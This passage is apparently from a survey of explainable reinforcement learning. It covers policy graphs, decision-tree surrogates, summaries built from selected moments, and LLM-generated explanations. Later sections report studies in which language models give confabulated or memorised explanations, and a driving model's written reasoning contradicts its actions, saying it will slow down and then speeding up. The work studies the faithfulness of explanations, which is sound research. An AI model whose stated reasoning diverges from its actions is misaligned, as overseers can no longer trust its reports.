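Here $p_{f0}$ and $p_{f1}$ are the shares of the group's states in which the feature is false and true, and $q_{f0}$ and $q_{f1}$ are the average values of those states. The algorithm splits a group on the feature with the largest absolute importance and repeats this until no feature's absolute importance exceeds a chosen limit. Counting the transitions between the final groups gives the probabilities for the graph.

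Topin and Veloso tested this on an artificial manufacturing problem, in which an agent has to make parts that require other parts. The number of states doubled with every extra part, up to about a billion, while the number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of parts. With a tenth of the states to learn from, the algorithm correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. When each action always had the same effect, the graph predicted the agent's later actions consistently well. When chance was involved, its predictions got worse with each further step, because the graph is built on the assumption that the next group depends only on the current one. Topin and Veloso measured the graphs' size and accuracy but did not test whether a reader could follow them.

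Grouping by value can also merge states that a user would want to keep apart. Suppose the robot's depot has a north door to the corridor and a south door to a loading yard. Parcels taken through the south door arrive on time with probability 0.7 and never break. For ordinary parcels, both routes are worth 7. If the robot drives forward at either door, the two states have the same action and the same value, so the algorithm can merge them. With equal numbers of trips from each door, the merged node would give a 0.8 chance of arriving on time and a 0.1 chance of damage, which is wrong for both doors.

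### Decision trees and fidelity

A decision tree represents a policy as a series of tests on the state, with an action at the end of each branch. Like a policy graph that picks actions, it is a surrogate, meaning a simpler copy of the original policy. Its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original's actions or performance.

The best-known way to produce such a tree is VIPER, by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. The original policy first controls the system while the algorithm records its states and actions, and the algorithm fits a tree to them. The tree then takes over, which leads it into states that the original would have avoided. The algorithm labels these states with the original's actions, adds them to the data and fits a new tree. After several rounds it keeps the tree that does best. When it selects training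 examples, it favours states where a wrong action would be expensive, using the weight

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes played Pong perfectly this way, given the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the pixels. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify, and in a simplified Pong their solver found a situation where the tree would lose. A tree of several hundred nodes is much less useful to a human reader. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits trees to 16 leaves to keep them interpretable.

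There are two common ways to measure how good a copy $\hat\pi$ is. One is the share of states in which it agrees with the original, and the other is how much reward is lost when it acts in the original's place:

$$\text{agreement}=\Pr_{s\sim d}\big[\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\big],\qquad \text{gap}=V^{\pi}(s_0)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_0)$$

The distribution $d$ weights each state, usually according to how often one of the two policies visits it. Terminology varies. *MoËT* (2019), for example, uses "fidelity" only for closeness to the original policy and treats reward separately.

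Both measures give little weight to rare states. The smallest possible tree for the delivery robot is a single leaf with the instruction "corridor". It agrees with the robot on 90% of departures and earns 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6 per trip, about 98% of the original's 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 6.75. But it omits everything the robot does differently for fragile parcels, so a customer with a vase who relied on it would expect the wrong route.

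The two measures can also rank copies differently. Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which one copy departs from the original at a tiny share of steps and earns nothing, while another departs at a substantial share and earns almost as much as the original. A copy's reward depends on whether its mistakes fall on critical decisions, which is why VIPER weights its examples.

Measuring how certain a graph is about the next action doesn't solve this. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine an agent at a traffic light that earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. The light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent goes up on green, left on yellow, and in a random direction other than up on red. Now suppose a graph has to merge two of the colours. Merging red and yellow preserves the one decision that earns a reward, while merging green and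 yellow loses it. But the average uncertainty about the action is 1.15 bits for the good graph and 0.95 for the bad one, so a designer who wanted certainty would choose the bad graph. (The paper gives 0.89 and 0.71, which leads to the same choice.)

Topin, Milani and colleagues note in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that a tree fitted to an already trained policy can be arbitrarily worse than the original. They instead change the learning problem so that the agent's policy is always equivalent to a tree, which leaves no copy whose fidelity needs checking. This has to be done when the agent is trained, so it doesn't help people who need to explain an existing one.

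### Does equal performance mean the same process?

In *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, Gimenez-Abalos (2024) argues that the performance gap between a policy graph and the original agent is a good measure of how far to trust the graph. Gimenez-Abalos reasons that if the two perform equally well, they must behave similarly in everything critical to the task, so the graph's explanations "must capture the same processes the original agent does".

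The loading yard provides a counterexample. Suppose a robot carries only ordinary parcels and takes the corridor in the morning and the yard in the afternoon. Both routes are worth 7. If the graph's predicates leave out the time of day, the depot is one node with a probability of 0.5 for each route, and a copy that acts from this graph picks a route at random. It also earns 7 on average, so the gap is zero. But because the copy ignores the time of day, it chooses the same route as the original only half the time. This matters to a customer who has a vase to send and would lose 30 if it broke. The corridor is worth 3 to them and the yard 7, so they should wait until the afternoon, but they couldn't learn this from the graph.

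The claim about critical behaviour can be defended on the grounds that the choice of route wasn't critical by the robot's own rewards. The conclusion about processes still doesn't follow, because even perfect agreement on actions wouldn't establish it. The robot that waters plants by a timer can act exactly like a copy that checks the soil. Similarly, a robot that always takes the corridor out of habit has the same policy graph as one that calculated that the corridor was worth more, although only the second could switch to the street if the penalty for damage rose.

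Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues are more cautious in their joint paper. They tested graphs in a simulated kitchen where two agents cook and deliver onion soup, and found that a copy sometimes earned more reward than the original policy. They take this as a sign that the copy may have captured a different policy.

Their results also show when the gap is useful. In one layout, each agent could reach only some of the equipment, so the two had to pass things over a counter. The original pair scored about 108. When the graph's predicates left out the partner's position, the copy's team scored nothing, even if the predicates included what the partner was holding. Adding the partner's position brought the score back to roughly the original level. (The paper's formula subtracts the copy's reward from the original's, but the figures in its table only make sense if the subtraction is reversed.) A large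 gap therefore shows that the copy lacks something important, but a small gap is weaker evidence that nothing important is missing, especially when the original score was low. Copies of an agent that acted at random came within about a point of the original team's score, but that score was only about 22 in one layout and 8 in the other.

### Adding purposes to the graph

A rule such as "I take the street when the parcel is fragile" refers only to the situation, but people usually explain their actions by their goals. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues extend policy graphs to give explanations based on goals, without needing access to the agent's rewards or internal workings.

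The user starts by proposing a desire $d$, which consists of a set of nodes $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ that fulfils the desire there. For the delivery robot, this could be handing over the parcel when the robot has reached the customer on time. The robot's intention at node $s$ is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

$$I_d(s)=\sum_{p\in\mathcal P(s,d)}P(p)\;P\big(a_d\mid \text{last node of }p\big)$$

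The set $\mathcal P(s,d)$ contains every path from $s$ that reaches a node in $S_d$ without fulfilling the desire along the way, and $P(p)$ is the product of the graph's probabilities along path $p$. The algorithm works backwards from $S_d$ and stops when the remaining contributions are very small. It explains an agent's action by checking whether the action was expected to increase one of these intentions.

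If the robot always hands over the parcel on arrival, its intention to deliver on time is 0.9 when it leaves with an ordinary parcel and 0.6 with a fragile one. The user also sets a commitment threshold $C$, and the explainer attributes an intention to the agent only where $I_d(s)$ is at least $C$. Interpretability is then the share of the time for which the agent has an attributed intention, and reliability is the chance that it fulfils an intention once attributed. Counting only the moment of departure:

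| Threshold | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.9 |

The higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable, but leaves the robot without a purpose whenever it carries a fragile parcel.

Reliability in this sense means only that a prediction comes true, so a desire can score highly without being the agent's purpose. For example, if the robot passes a reception desk on every ordinary trip down the corridor, a proposed desire to pass the desk would score 1, higher than punctual delivery, even though the desk is just on the way. The method relies on users to propose sensible desires, and their proposals will reflect what they would want in the agent's place.

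In the kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, one trained agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with probability 0.91. In another layout, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, because they were mostly idle. The random agent also scored well on reliability, since random moves from a few positions will eventually deliver something. Only its very low interpretability distinguished it from an agent with goals. In the layout where the copy's score depended heavily on the partner's position, the intention measures barely differed between graphs with and without that position, so a designer who relied on them could have chosen a graph whose copy scored nothing.

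The method is probably most useful when it can't attribute an intention to the agent. In one recorded run, this lasted for about 80 steps. The researchers found that both pots were full of soup and the partner wasn't passing a plate. Later in the run, the agent stood next to the serving area holding soup but kept trying to interact with an onion on the counter. The graph had no node for this situation because it had never occurred in the 1,500 episodes used to build the graph. The researchers suspect that the agent hadn't met it in training either. Summaries built from observation share this difficulty, since the agent may also never have learned to handle situations too rare to appear in the log.

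### Teams without a central controller

When several agents work together, a user given a separate graph for each agent still has to work out how they coordinate. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) addresses teams in which each agent follows its own policy, sees only its surroundings and shares no clock with the others.

The algorithm summarizes each run as a Hasse diagram, which shows which tasks came before others. Suppose one robot unlocks a gate and then helps to lift a crate, while another charges its battery and then helps with the same crate. The algorithm goes through each robot's completed tasks in order, adds a node for each new task, notes which robots took part, and draws an arrow from the robot's previous task. Finally, it removes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant. Here, arrows lead from the gate and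 from the battery to the crate, but none connects the gate and the battery, because the robots' records don't show which came first.

The same diagrams help answer questions about when agents do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. The answers use "must" for tasks whose order is known and "may" for those whose order is uncertain. For example, an answer might be that task A must be complete before two robots can do task C, and that task B may need to be. The "must" comes from simulated runs, so if the robots always did A first in those runs, the explanation could present A as a requirement even though C was possible without it.

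In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, each diagram had 20 nodes and 19 arrows, while a set of abstract policy graphs had 1,274 nodes and 1,270 arrows. This comparison favors the diagrams, because each one covers a single run and the policy graphs covered 100. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing users the most frequent diagram, but in their largest search-and-rescue test, all 100 runs produced different diagrams. The written explanations can also become unwieldy. In the warehouse, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

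In the first of two user studies, 20 participants answered six questions with the new summaries and six with the policy graphs. The questions asked which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to precede another. Participants got 4.25 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the policy graphs (p ≤ 0.01). Some of this clear improvement may be due to presentation, since the new summaries came as a table of assignments, a list of ordering rules and the three most frequent plans. Participants barely noticed the benefit. Of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher (p ≤ 0.04), and one such result among seven could easily be chance.

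In the second study, 21 participants used written explanations to predict what a rescue team would do. The baseline explanations came from a version of Hayes and Shah's method that explained each robot separately and merged the results, without any uncertain conditions. With the new explanations, participants answered more questions correctly for all three types of question, by more than two standard deviations each time, and gave higher ratings on all seven scales. The study is good evidence that people predict a team badly when an explanation ignores how its members depend on each other, but weaker evidence of how the new method would compare with another one designed for teams.

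### Showing selected moments

An explainer can also leave the policy as it is and show users a few well-chosen moments. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments when the agent's decision matters most. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes it, the algorithm runs the agent in simulation and scores each state by the difference between its best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

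One method summarizes a policy with a fixed number of clips, each showing an important state and the steps around it. It replaces the least important clip whenever it finds a more important state. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, which leaves room for less important but different scenes.

Participants judged agents' abilities better with these summaries than with baseline summaries, and the variant improved their judgements further. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the agents were three Pacman players with different amounts of training, and that moments chosen by importance tend to show an agent's best performance. They may therefore reveal little about its limitations. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents that act similarly in the important states can look alike in such summaries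 and still differ greatly in overall ability.

The basic version can easily miss a rare case. For the delivery robot, leaving the depot scores 7 − 5.5 = 1.5 with an ordinary parcel and 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 with a fragile one. If these are the highest scores and the summary has room for five clips, it keeps the first five departures. The chance that none of them involves a fragile parcel is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

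The summary also depends on whose Q-values the explainer uses. If they are the agent's own estimates, and those estimates rate a disastrous action too highly, the state gets a low score and probably won't appear in the summary. The user then doesn't see the state where they most need to intervene. Q-values calculated from an independent environment model would avoid this if the model includes the danger.

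Viewers must also guess what the agent does in the states that the clips leave out. They might assume that it acts the same way in similar states, or they might infer its goals and use those to predict its actions. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations in which summaries designed for one way of guessing led to worse reconstructions of the policy when the viewer used the other. Its study with people found that the way they guess depends on the context, so no single selection of clips is likely to suit every viewer.

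### Defining a behaviour as a number

None of these summaries lets a user pick out a pattern and ask about it. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that works well except that it plays the same song for 10% of requests. The song itself is fine, so explaining any single choice would be pointless, and an explanation of the whole policy would mostly concern other music.

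They propose to define a behaviour as a function that assigns a number to each policy:

$$m:\Pi\to\mathbb R$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies, and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The definition reflects four requirements. A behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees and is limited to certain situations or types of action. In the simplest case, $m$ is the average probability of an action over a fixed set of situations $D$. For the delivery robot, one could measure how readily it takes fragile parcels through the corridor:

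$$m(\pi)=\mathbb E_{s\sim D}\big[\pi(\text{corridor}\mid s)\big],\qquad D=\text{departures with a fragile parcel}$$

The original robot scores 0 and the single-leaf tree scores 1. These scores show a difference that was hidden by 90% agreement and 98% of the performance, but only to someone who already suspects that fragile parcels matter.

Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that choosing $D$ is the hard part. If a measure of overtaking checks whether a car changes lanes 20 metres behind another, it can miss a policy that changes lanes at 10 metres. A policy may also act nonsensically in situations it never reaches by itself, and including those situations would distort its score. In their demonstration, they measure a simulated car's tendency to steer or accelerate into a crash, using six hand-picked situations.

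Rachum and colleagues define what to explain and describe how three existing methods could explain why $m(\pi)$ is high, but they don't implement any of them. Shapley values could divide the score among the features of the state, and a second method could search for the smallest change in the policy that would lower the score. Neither would distinguish a robot that calculates its route from one that follows a habit, because $m$ depends only on the probabilities of actions. The third method traces the score back to the training experiences that raised it, so it could help show how a pattern arose. However, it needs the training record, and it measures only how each experience affected the current round of training, not how that round changed the agent's later experiences.

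## Explanations written by language models

Readers have to know how to interpret a decision tree or a policy graph, and most customers would rather have a sentence. Large language models can write that sentence in two different situations. In the first, the language model describes another agent's policy from whatever information it is given. In the second, the policy itself contains a language model, which writes out its reasoning before the policy acts. A description of another agent's decision is written afterward and can't have caused it, but a policy's own written reasoning might have caused its decision, so that has to be checked.

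### From a decision path to a paragraph

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, describe agents from the outside in three steps:

1. Fit a decision tree to the agent's behaviour.
2. For the decision in question, follow the tree from its root to a leaf and write down every condition on the way. This list is the decision path.
3. Give a language model a description of the environment, three worked examples by a human expert, the decision path and the action, and ask why the agent acted as it did.

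The paper slightly understates the method's requirements when it says that only observed states and actions are needed. Like VIPER, the method also requires knowing what the agent would do in new states, which a log can't show. The explainer therefore needs access to the policy, though not to the planner.

The main test was a simulated search and rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, "Search" agents explore every room first, and "Fixed" agents walk a set route and ignore everything. The researchers wrote these policies by hand, so they knew the correct explanation in each case. However, a tree probably fits hand-written rules better than it fits a neural network.

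Different strategies often produce the same move. An engineer who goes east might be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room. The decision path helps distinguish the two, because a Search engineer's path consists mostly of checks for unexplored rooms, while a Rescue engineer's path includes checks for rubble. The table shows the share of explanations in which GPT-4 named the right strategy. The Rescue and Search figures are each based on 20 explanations, all of ambiguous moves.

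| What GPT-4 received besides the task | Rescue | Search | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Samples of the agent's states and actions | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| Only the current state and action | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 described almost every agent as a rescuer. No model could have done better except by luck given only the current state and action, because an ambiguous move fits more than one strategy. The correct answer was that the strategy couldn't be determined, but GPT-4 instead described what a rescue team would sensibly do. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a newer one given the same input would lack the same information.

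Even with the path, the explanations for Search agents with a distant goal named the right strategy 90% of the time but the right room only 25% of the time. GPT-4 also predicted each agent's next action from the explanation it had written. With the path, it was right 80 to 95% of the time in five of the six combinations of strategy and type of goal. The exception was Rescue agents about to reach their goal, at 40%, because the path covers only the current action and gives little information about what follows. For Fixed agents, GPT-4 predicted better from samples (65%) than from the path (40%), although it recognized only that the agents went north and south and never gave the right reason.

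*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports how often explanations contained hallucinations, meaning false statements or faulty reasoning presented as fact. The rate was 0 to 15% for explanations with the path, depending on the situation, and 12 to 60% for those with only the current state and action. For Fixed agents, samples raised the rate from 30% to 57%, apparently because GPT-4 made more cautious claims when it had less information.

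The system also leaves some decisions unexplained, because it explains an action only when the tree would have chosen the same one. This is a sensible precaution, but the tree's choice differed from the Search engineer's 17% of the time, and from that of the agent in another test environment 25% of the time. The unexplained decisions may well be the agent's least typical ones, which users are most likely to ask about.

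### What readers did with the explanations

In the 2025 study, 29 people, mostly students, watched an agent move, guessed its next action, read an explanation and guessed again. Some explanations came from the language model, with either the path or the samples. Others came from a template that simply listed the path's conditions, or from a human expert. The odds of a correct guess were between 4 and 18 times higher with the path-based explanations than with the template, the sample-based explanations or none at all. (The paper's main text and its appendix disagree about which ratio belongs to which comparison, but all three differences are significant.)

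Zhang and colleagues conclude that their path-based explanations perform on a par with an expert's, since the two led to similar accuracy. However, their test had little chance of finding a difference. It uses only the cases in which one kind of explanation led to a correct guess and the other didn't. There were 16 of these, and the reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. The result would have been significant only if the split had been at least as uneven as 13 to 3.

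Participants' preferences appear to be an unreliable measure of an explanation's quality. When they compared explanations side by side, they clearly preferred the expert's (p < 0.001). They also preferred the path-based text to the template, but not significantly to the sample-based text, which had been much worse for predicting. In interviews, some said they had accepted a sample-based explanation despite knowing that it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of a different agent. By contrast, the 2023 study, with 40 participants, found a clear preference for path-based over sample-based text and no preference for the expert's.

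Participants also marked whatever they thought was wrong. Their marks were not significantly related to the real errors, so the researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations. The data are too imprecise to show this. The odds ratio was 1.62, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 10, so people could be quite good at detecting them. It is safer to conclude that real errors had no significant effect on how well participants predicted and, in most comparisons, no significant effect on which text they preferred.

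### What fluent text can add

Participants predicted worse with the template, even though it gave them the same conditions that the language model had received. So fluent text can add understanding, and one of the expert's worked examples shows how. The path in that example has 32 conditions, most of them as unhelpful as "engineer is not in room (3, 2)". The explanation mentions only one, that room (2, 2) contains rubble, and suggests that the engineer is going there to remove it.

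The rubble is in the path, but the purpose isn't. A decision path contains conditions and an action, so any purpose in the text has to come from the writer's general knowledge. Information theory sets a limit here. Let $B$ be some fact about the agent, $X$ the input to the language model, $K$ its general knowledge and $T$ the text. The model produces $T$ from $X$ and $K$ alone, so

$$I(B;T\mid K)\le I(B;X\mid K)$$

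where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another to someone who already has $K$. A better language model can get closer to this limit but can't pass it. If the decision path doesn't show whether a robot followed a timer, neither can the most eloquent paragraph about that path.

For the delivery robot that sends fragile parcels by the street, the path would be "parcel is fragile", followed by "street". A language model might well write that the robot takes the street because fragile parcels are safer there. The path shows that the robot takes the street when a parcel is fragile, but it contains no breakage rates, so the model has added the claim about safety. That claim happens to be true. But if the robot used the street for fragile parcels only because somebody had programmed it to pass a weighing station there, the path would be identical and the model would probably write the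 same sentence. Customers can't tell from the sentence which part is based on the path.

A conversation in Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, the first short version of the work, shows how a language model's explanation can go wrong. A user asks why a medic ignored a victim in a particular room. GPT-4 suggests that the observation may have missed the victim, or that the medic didn't consider the victim, which could be a flaw in the medic's decision-making algorithm. GPT-4's only evidence was that the victim didn't appear in the path. The medic seems to have been following a rule that the researchers had deliberately given it, which was to explore every room before rescuing anyone.

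The risk that a language model will explain from general knowledge is greater when the task is famous. In Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, a program has to land a spacecraft upright between two markers. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) collected 44 failed landings and asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain each one from the recorded flight. They then removed every mention of the task's name, reversed the description of the craft's state and asked again. An explanation based on the flight record should hold up better under these changes than one based on memory.

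When the task was disguised, explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while DeepSeek-R1's became more correct. All three models scored about the same or better on the other measures, such as helpfulness and coherence. The explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 therefore read as well as before, which would have given readers no sign that they were less accurate.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two models had been reciting from memory. The name also indicates what the craft is supposed to do, and a person who didn't know that it had to land might explain the crash badly too. On the other hand, the researchers suspect that their disguise didn't completely suppress the models' memories. GPT-5 also scored the explanations, including its own, and one of the researchers checked the scores by hand.

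One remedy is to give the language model better information about the agent. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) used the policy network's internals to score how much each feature had influenced the action, and gave these scores to the language models. They rated the explanations for sound logic and for agreement with the scores. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning often produced errors. Repeated criticism and revision improved larger models by an average of 23% on logic and 17% on agreement, and extra training improved smaller ones by 58% and 52%. Neither method gave the models new information about the policy, so the errors had come from misusing facts already in the prompt.

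The language model's knowledge of the environment can also be wrong. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) test this knowledge against a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a formal description of the task. They deliberately choose hard cases and ask questions such as which action is best in a given state or whether the goal is still within reach. Across seven small environments, a reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized one 70%, while a very small one did worse than random guessing.

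Gross and Spieker regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. It isn't sufficient, because the questions are about the best possible behaviour, not why a particular agent did something. But it isn't always necessary either. For example, "The robot waters when its timer runs out" can be a faithful explanation even if it comes from a model with no knowledge of plants.

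### Turning the text back into rules

A program can still check whether an explanation fits the agent's behaviour when readers can't tell which parts of it have evidence behind them. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) convert explanations into rules and run them. Their framework extends Hayes and Shah's method for answering questions such as "when do you take the street?"

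A user types a question, and a language model translates it into a database query that retrieves the relevant records of the agent's behaviour. An algorithm replaces the numbers with levels such as "low" and "high", groups similar records and keeps the most frequent conditions. A template turns these conditions into text. Three language models tested for this last step all left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest. The language model is therefore used only to interpret the question, so it cannot add details to the answer.

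To check the answer, the program treats each condition as a rule. If several actions share a condition, it picks the one the agent took most often there. It then counts how often the rules match the agent's recorded actions, how many recorded states no rule covers, and how many conditions appear under more than one action. It also lets the rules control the system in the agent's place. Over four environments, the rules matched the agent 75% of the time on average with two levels per feature and 80% with five. In the easiest case, a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, fine-tuning the levels raised the match to 94%, and the rules could sometimes finish the task by themselves.

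Running the rules in place of the agent is a stricter test than counting how often they match its actions. In a pole-balancing task, two-level rules matched the agent's action 73% of the time but earned, on average, only 17% of the highest score in the comparison. Reading the rules would have given a user a fair idea of the agent's typical actions, but not of how it kept the pole up.

This makes the answers harder to read. One answer about a mobile-phone antenna lists five conditions on interference, signal quality and tilt that cover 19% of cases, then "OR" and five more that cover 4%, and so on. The check is also limited to behaviour. It would catch a false statement about when the delivery robot takes the street, but it can't test the reason "because fragile parcels are safer there".

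### Policies that write before they act

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Some of these models first write a few sentences describing the scene and the planned actions. This text looks like the ideal explanation because the agent itself produces it before acting.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, ask whether it is. They separate reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the policy reaches its decision, which they call faithful. Their setting is driving, where the text has three parts: a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a manoeuvre such as "keep lane" ($z_3$). If $o$ is the camera's observation and $a$ the planned trajectory, the policy is mechanistically faithful when overwriting any part $z_k$ with something else,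 $z'_k$, has exactly the effect that the chain of text implies:

$$p\big(a\mid do(z_k=z'_k),o,z_{<k}\big)=\mathbb E_{z_{k+1:K}\sim p(\cdot\mid z'_k)}\big[p(a\mid z_K)\big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of parts and $z_{<k}$ is the parts before $z_k$. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera image must not restore the original plan by another route. The underlying idea, that the written reasoning has to be a causal step towards the action, is sound. Taken literally, though, the condition is too strict, because $p(a\mid z_K)$ leaves out the image, and nobody could steer round a real corner knowing only the words "turn right".

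Behavioural faithfulness requires only consistency, which an observer can judge from the text and the action without intervening in the policy. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs for agreement: scene and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. A trace passes if all five agree. They point out that a policy can pass and still be mechanistically unfaithful if it computes the trajectory without using the text.

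There is also a proof that a mechanistically faithful policy must pass the consistency check, but it holds only if words keep their ordinary meaning. A car that always turned left when it wrote "turn right" would satisfy the causal definition of faithfulness but fail the check. Faithfulness and consistency are therefore separate properties, and a useful explanation needs both.

One experiment compared versions of a driving model called Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The later version often planned better trajectories even where an annotator judged its reasoning equal or worse, so better driving isn't evidence of better reasoning. The reasoning may still have influenced the driving, since a model can learn to carry out the same stated manoeuvre more precisely.

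They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge the five pairs, and rewarded a driving policy for consistency as well as accuracy. These are the results on about 20,000 new scenes from Germany:

| Training | Trajectory error | All five pairs consistent | Justification fits trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
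| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Compared with training for accuracy alone, consistency was 18 percentage points higher and trajectory error about 4% higher. Even the best policy gave inconsistent explanations in nearly 40% of scenes. Gemini, the Google model whose verdicts were used to train Pinocchio, also judged consistency in this test, so some of the gain may be specific to how Gemini judges. It agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

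A further test used 66 scenes into which Gemini had painted a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. Faced with the cyclist, the policy trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. The policy trained with Pinocchio responded properly to the hazard in both its text and its driving in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for a newer version of Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but in numbers of scenes it is 5 against 3. The Pinocchio policy's text responded in 12 scenes and its trajectory in 21, so both would have responded in about 12 × 21 / 66 ≈ 4 scenes even if they had nothing to do with each other. (The joint score is a little stricter than that, because the text also has to connect the manoeuvre with the hazard.)

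Changing the scene can't show whether the text affects the driving, because the image may influence each separately. Similarly, if the watering robot wrote "the soil is dry, so I will water" whenever its timer ran out, and the soil was always dry by then, the explanation would pass every consistency check. To find out whether the words affect the watering, someone has to replace them with "the soil is wet, so I will wait" and see whether the robot still waters.

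Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran this kind of test on a simulated robot arm. Instructions that named the wrong object made the robot fail far more often. In a second set of runs, they kept the wrong instructions but replaced the robot's written reasoning with what it would have written under the right ones. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, with improvement on all ten tasks, which shows that the written reasoning is a cause of this robot's actions.

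The written reasoning accounted for a little over half of the loss in success, which remained 38.0 points below normal after the text was changed. The wrong instruction presumably also affected the arm without passing through the text, although inserting the text may itself have done some harm, which Trinh and colleagues didn't measure. An explainer could not have learned this from even a complete record of the robot's finished behaviour, because the experiment depends on stopping the robot between writing and acting and changing what it wrote.

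## What the agent expected to happen

An experimenter can edit a robot arm's written reasoning before it acts, but an agent trained by ordinary Q-learning has only a number for each action, called a Q-value. Training builds this number from the futures that followed the action in the agent's experience. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) calls such a future the agent's intended outcome, defined as the estimate of $p(s_{t+n}\mid s_t,a_t,\pi)$, for every later step $n$, that is implicit in the Q-value for action $a_t$.

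An intended outcome can differ from what will happen. If the delivery robot was trained while the corridor was empty, simulating it in today's crowded corridor would predict its trip well but give the wrong answer about what it expected. The intentions that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues read from policy graphs are also forecasts of what will happen rather than of what the agent expected, since they are based on how often the agent fulfilled a desire in recorded behaviour.

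"Expected outcome" would be a more accurate name than "intended outcome". *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a legal definition by which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper suggests that applying this definition to an agent without a model of the world may stretch the idea of belief too far. The delivery robot's expected future also includes the 20% of parcels that break, and nobody would say that it intends to break them.

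### Why a value does not reveal the future behind it

Yau and colleagues use a problem with three states to argue that nobody can recover the intended outcome from a trained agent. The agent starts in $s_0$ and moves up to $s_1$ or down to $s_2$, with no reward for either move. In $s_1$, moving up earns 2 and moving down earns 1. In $s_2$, these rewards are swapped. The start is therefore worth 2 whether the agent plans to go up twice or down twice, and someone who knows only that value can't tell which it plans to do. Yau and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of this kind are impossible in any MDP with several optimal policies.

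The example supports only the weaker conclusion that a single value is ambiguous. An explainer who also has the policy can see which way the agent moves first, and with a correct model can follow it to the end. If the agent trained in the environment that the model describes, and learned it properly, this simulated future is also the one the agent expected.

The delivery robot is a better example, and it doesn't need a tie between optimal policies. Suppose one robot trained under normal conditions, where 90% of parcels sent through the corridor arrive on time and 20% break. A second robot trained in a month when the corridor was busy and every parcel was well padded, so 70% arrived on time and none broke. The first robot values the corridor at 7, as before, and the second also values it at 10 × 0.7 = 7. If both learned the street's figures correctly, they value the street at 5.5 and take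 the corridor. If the state also records nothing new until the trip ends, their Q-values agree everywhere.

An explainer with the policy, every Q-value and a perfect model of the site would report 0.9 and 0.2 for both robots. These forecasts are correct for both, but they match only what the first robot expected. The robots differ only in their training, which the explainer has no access to.

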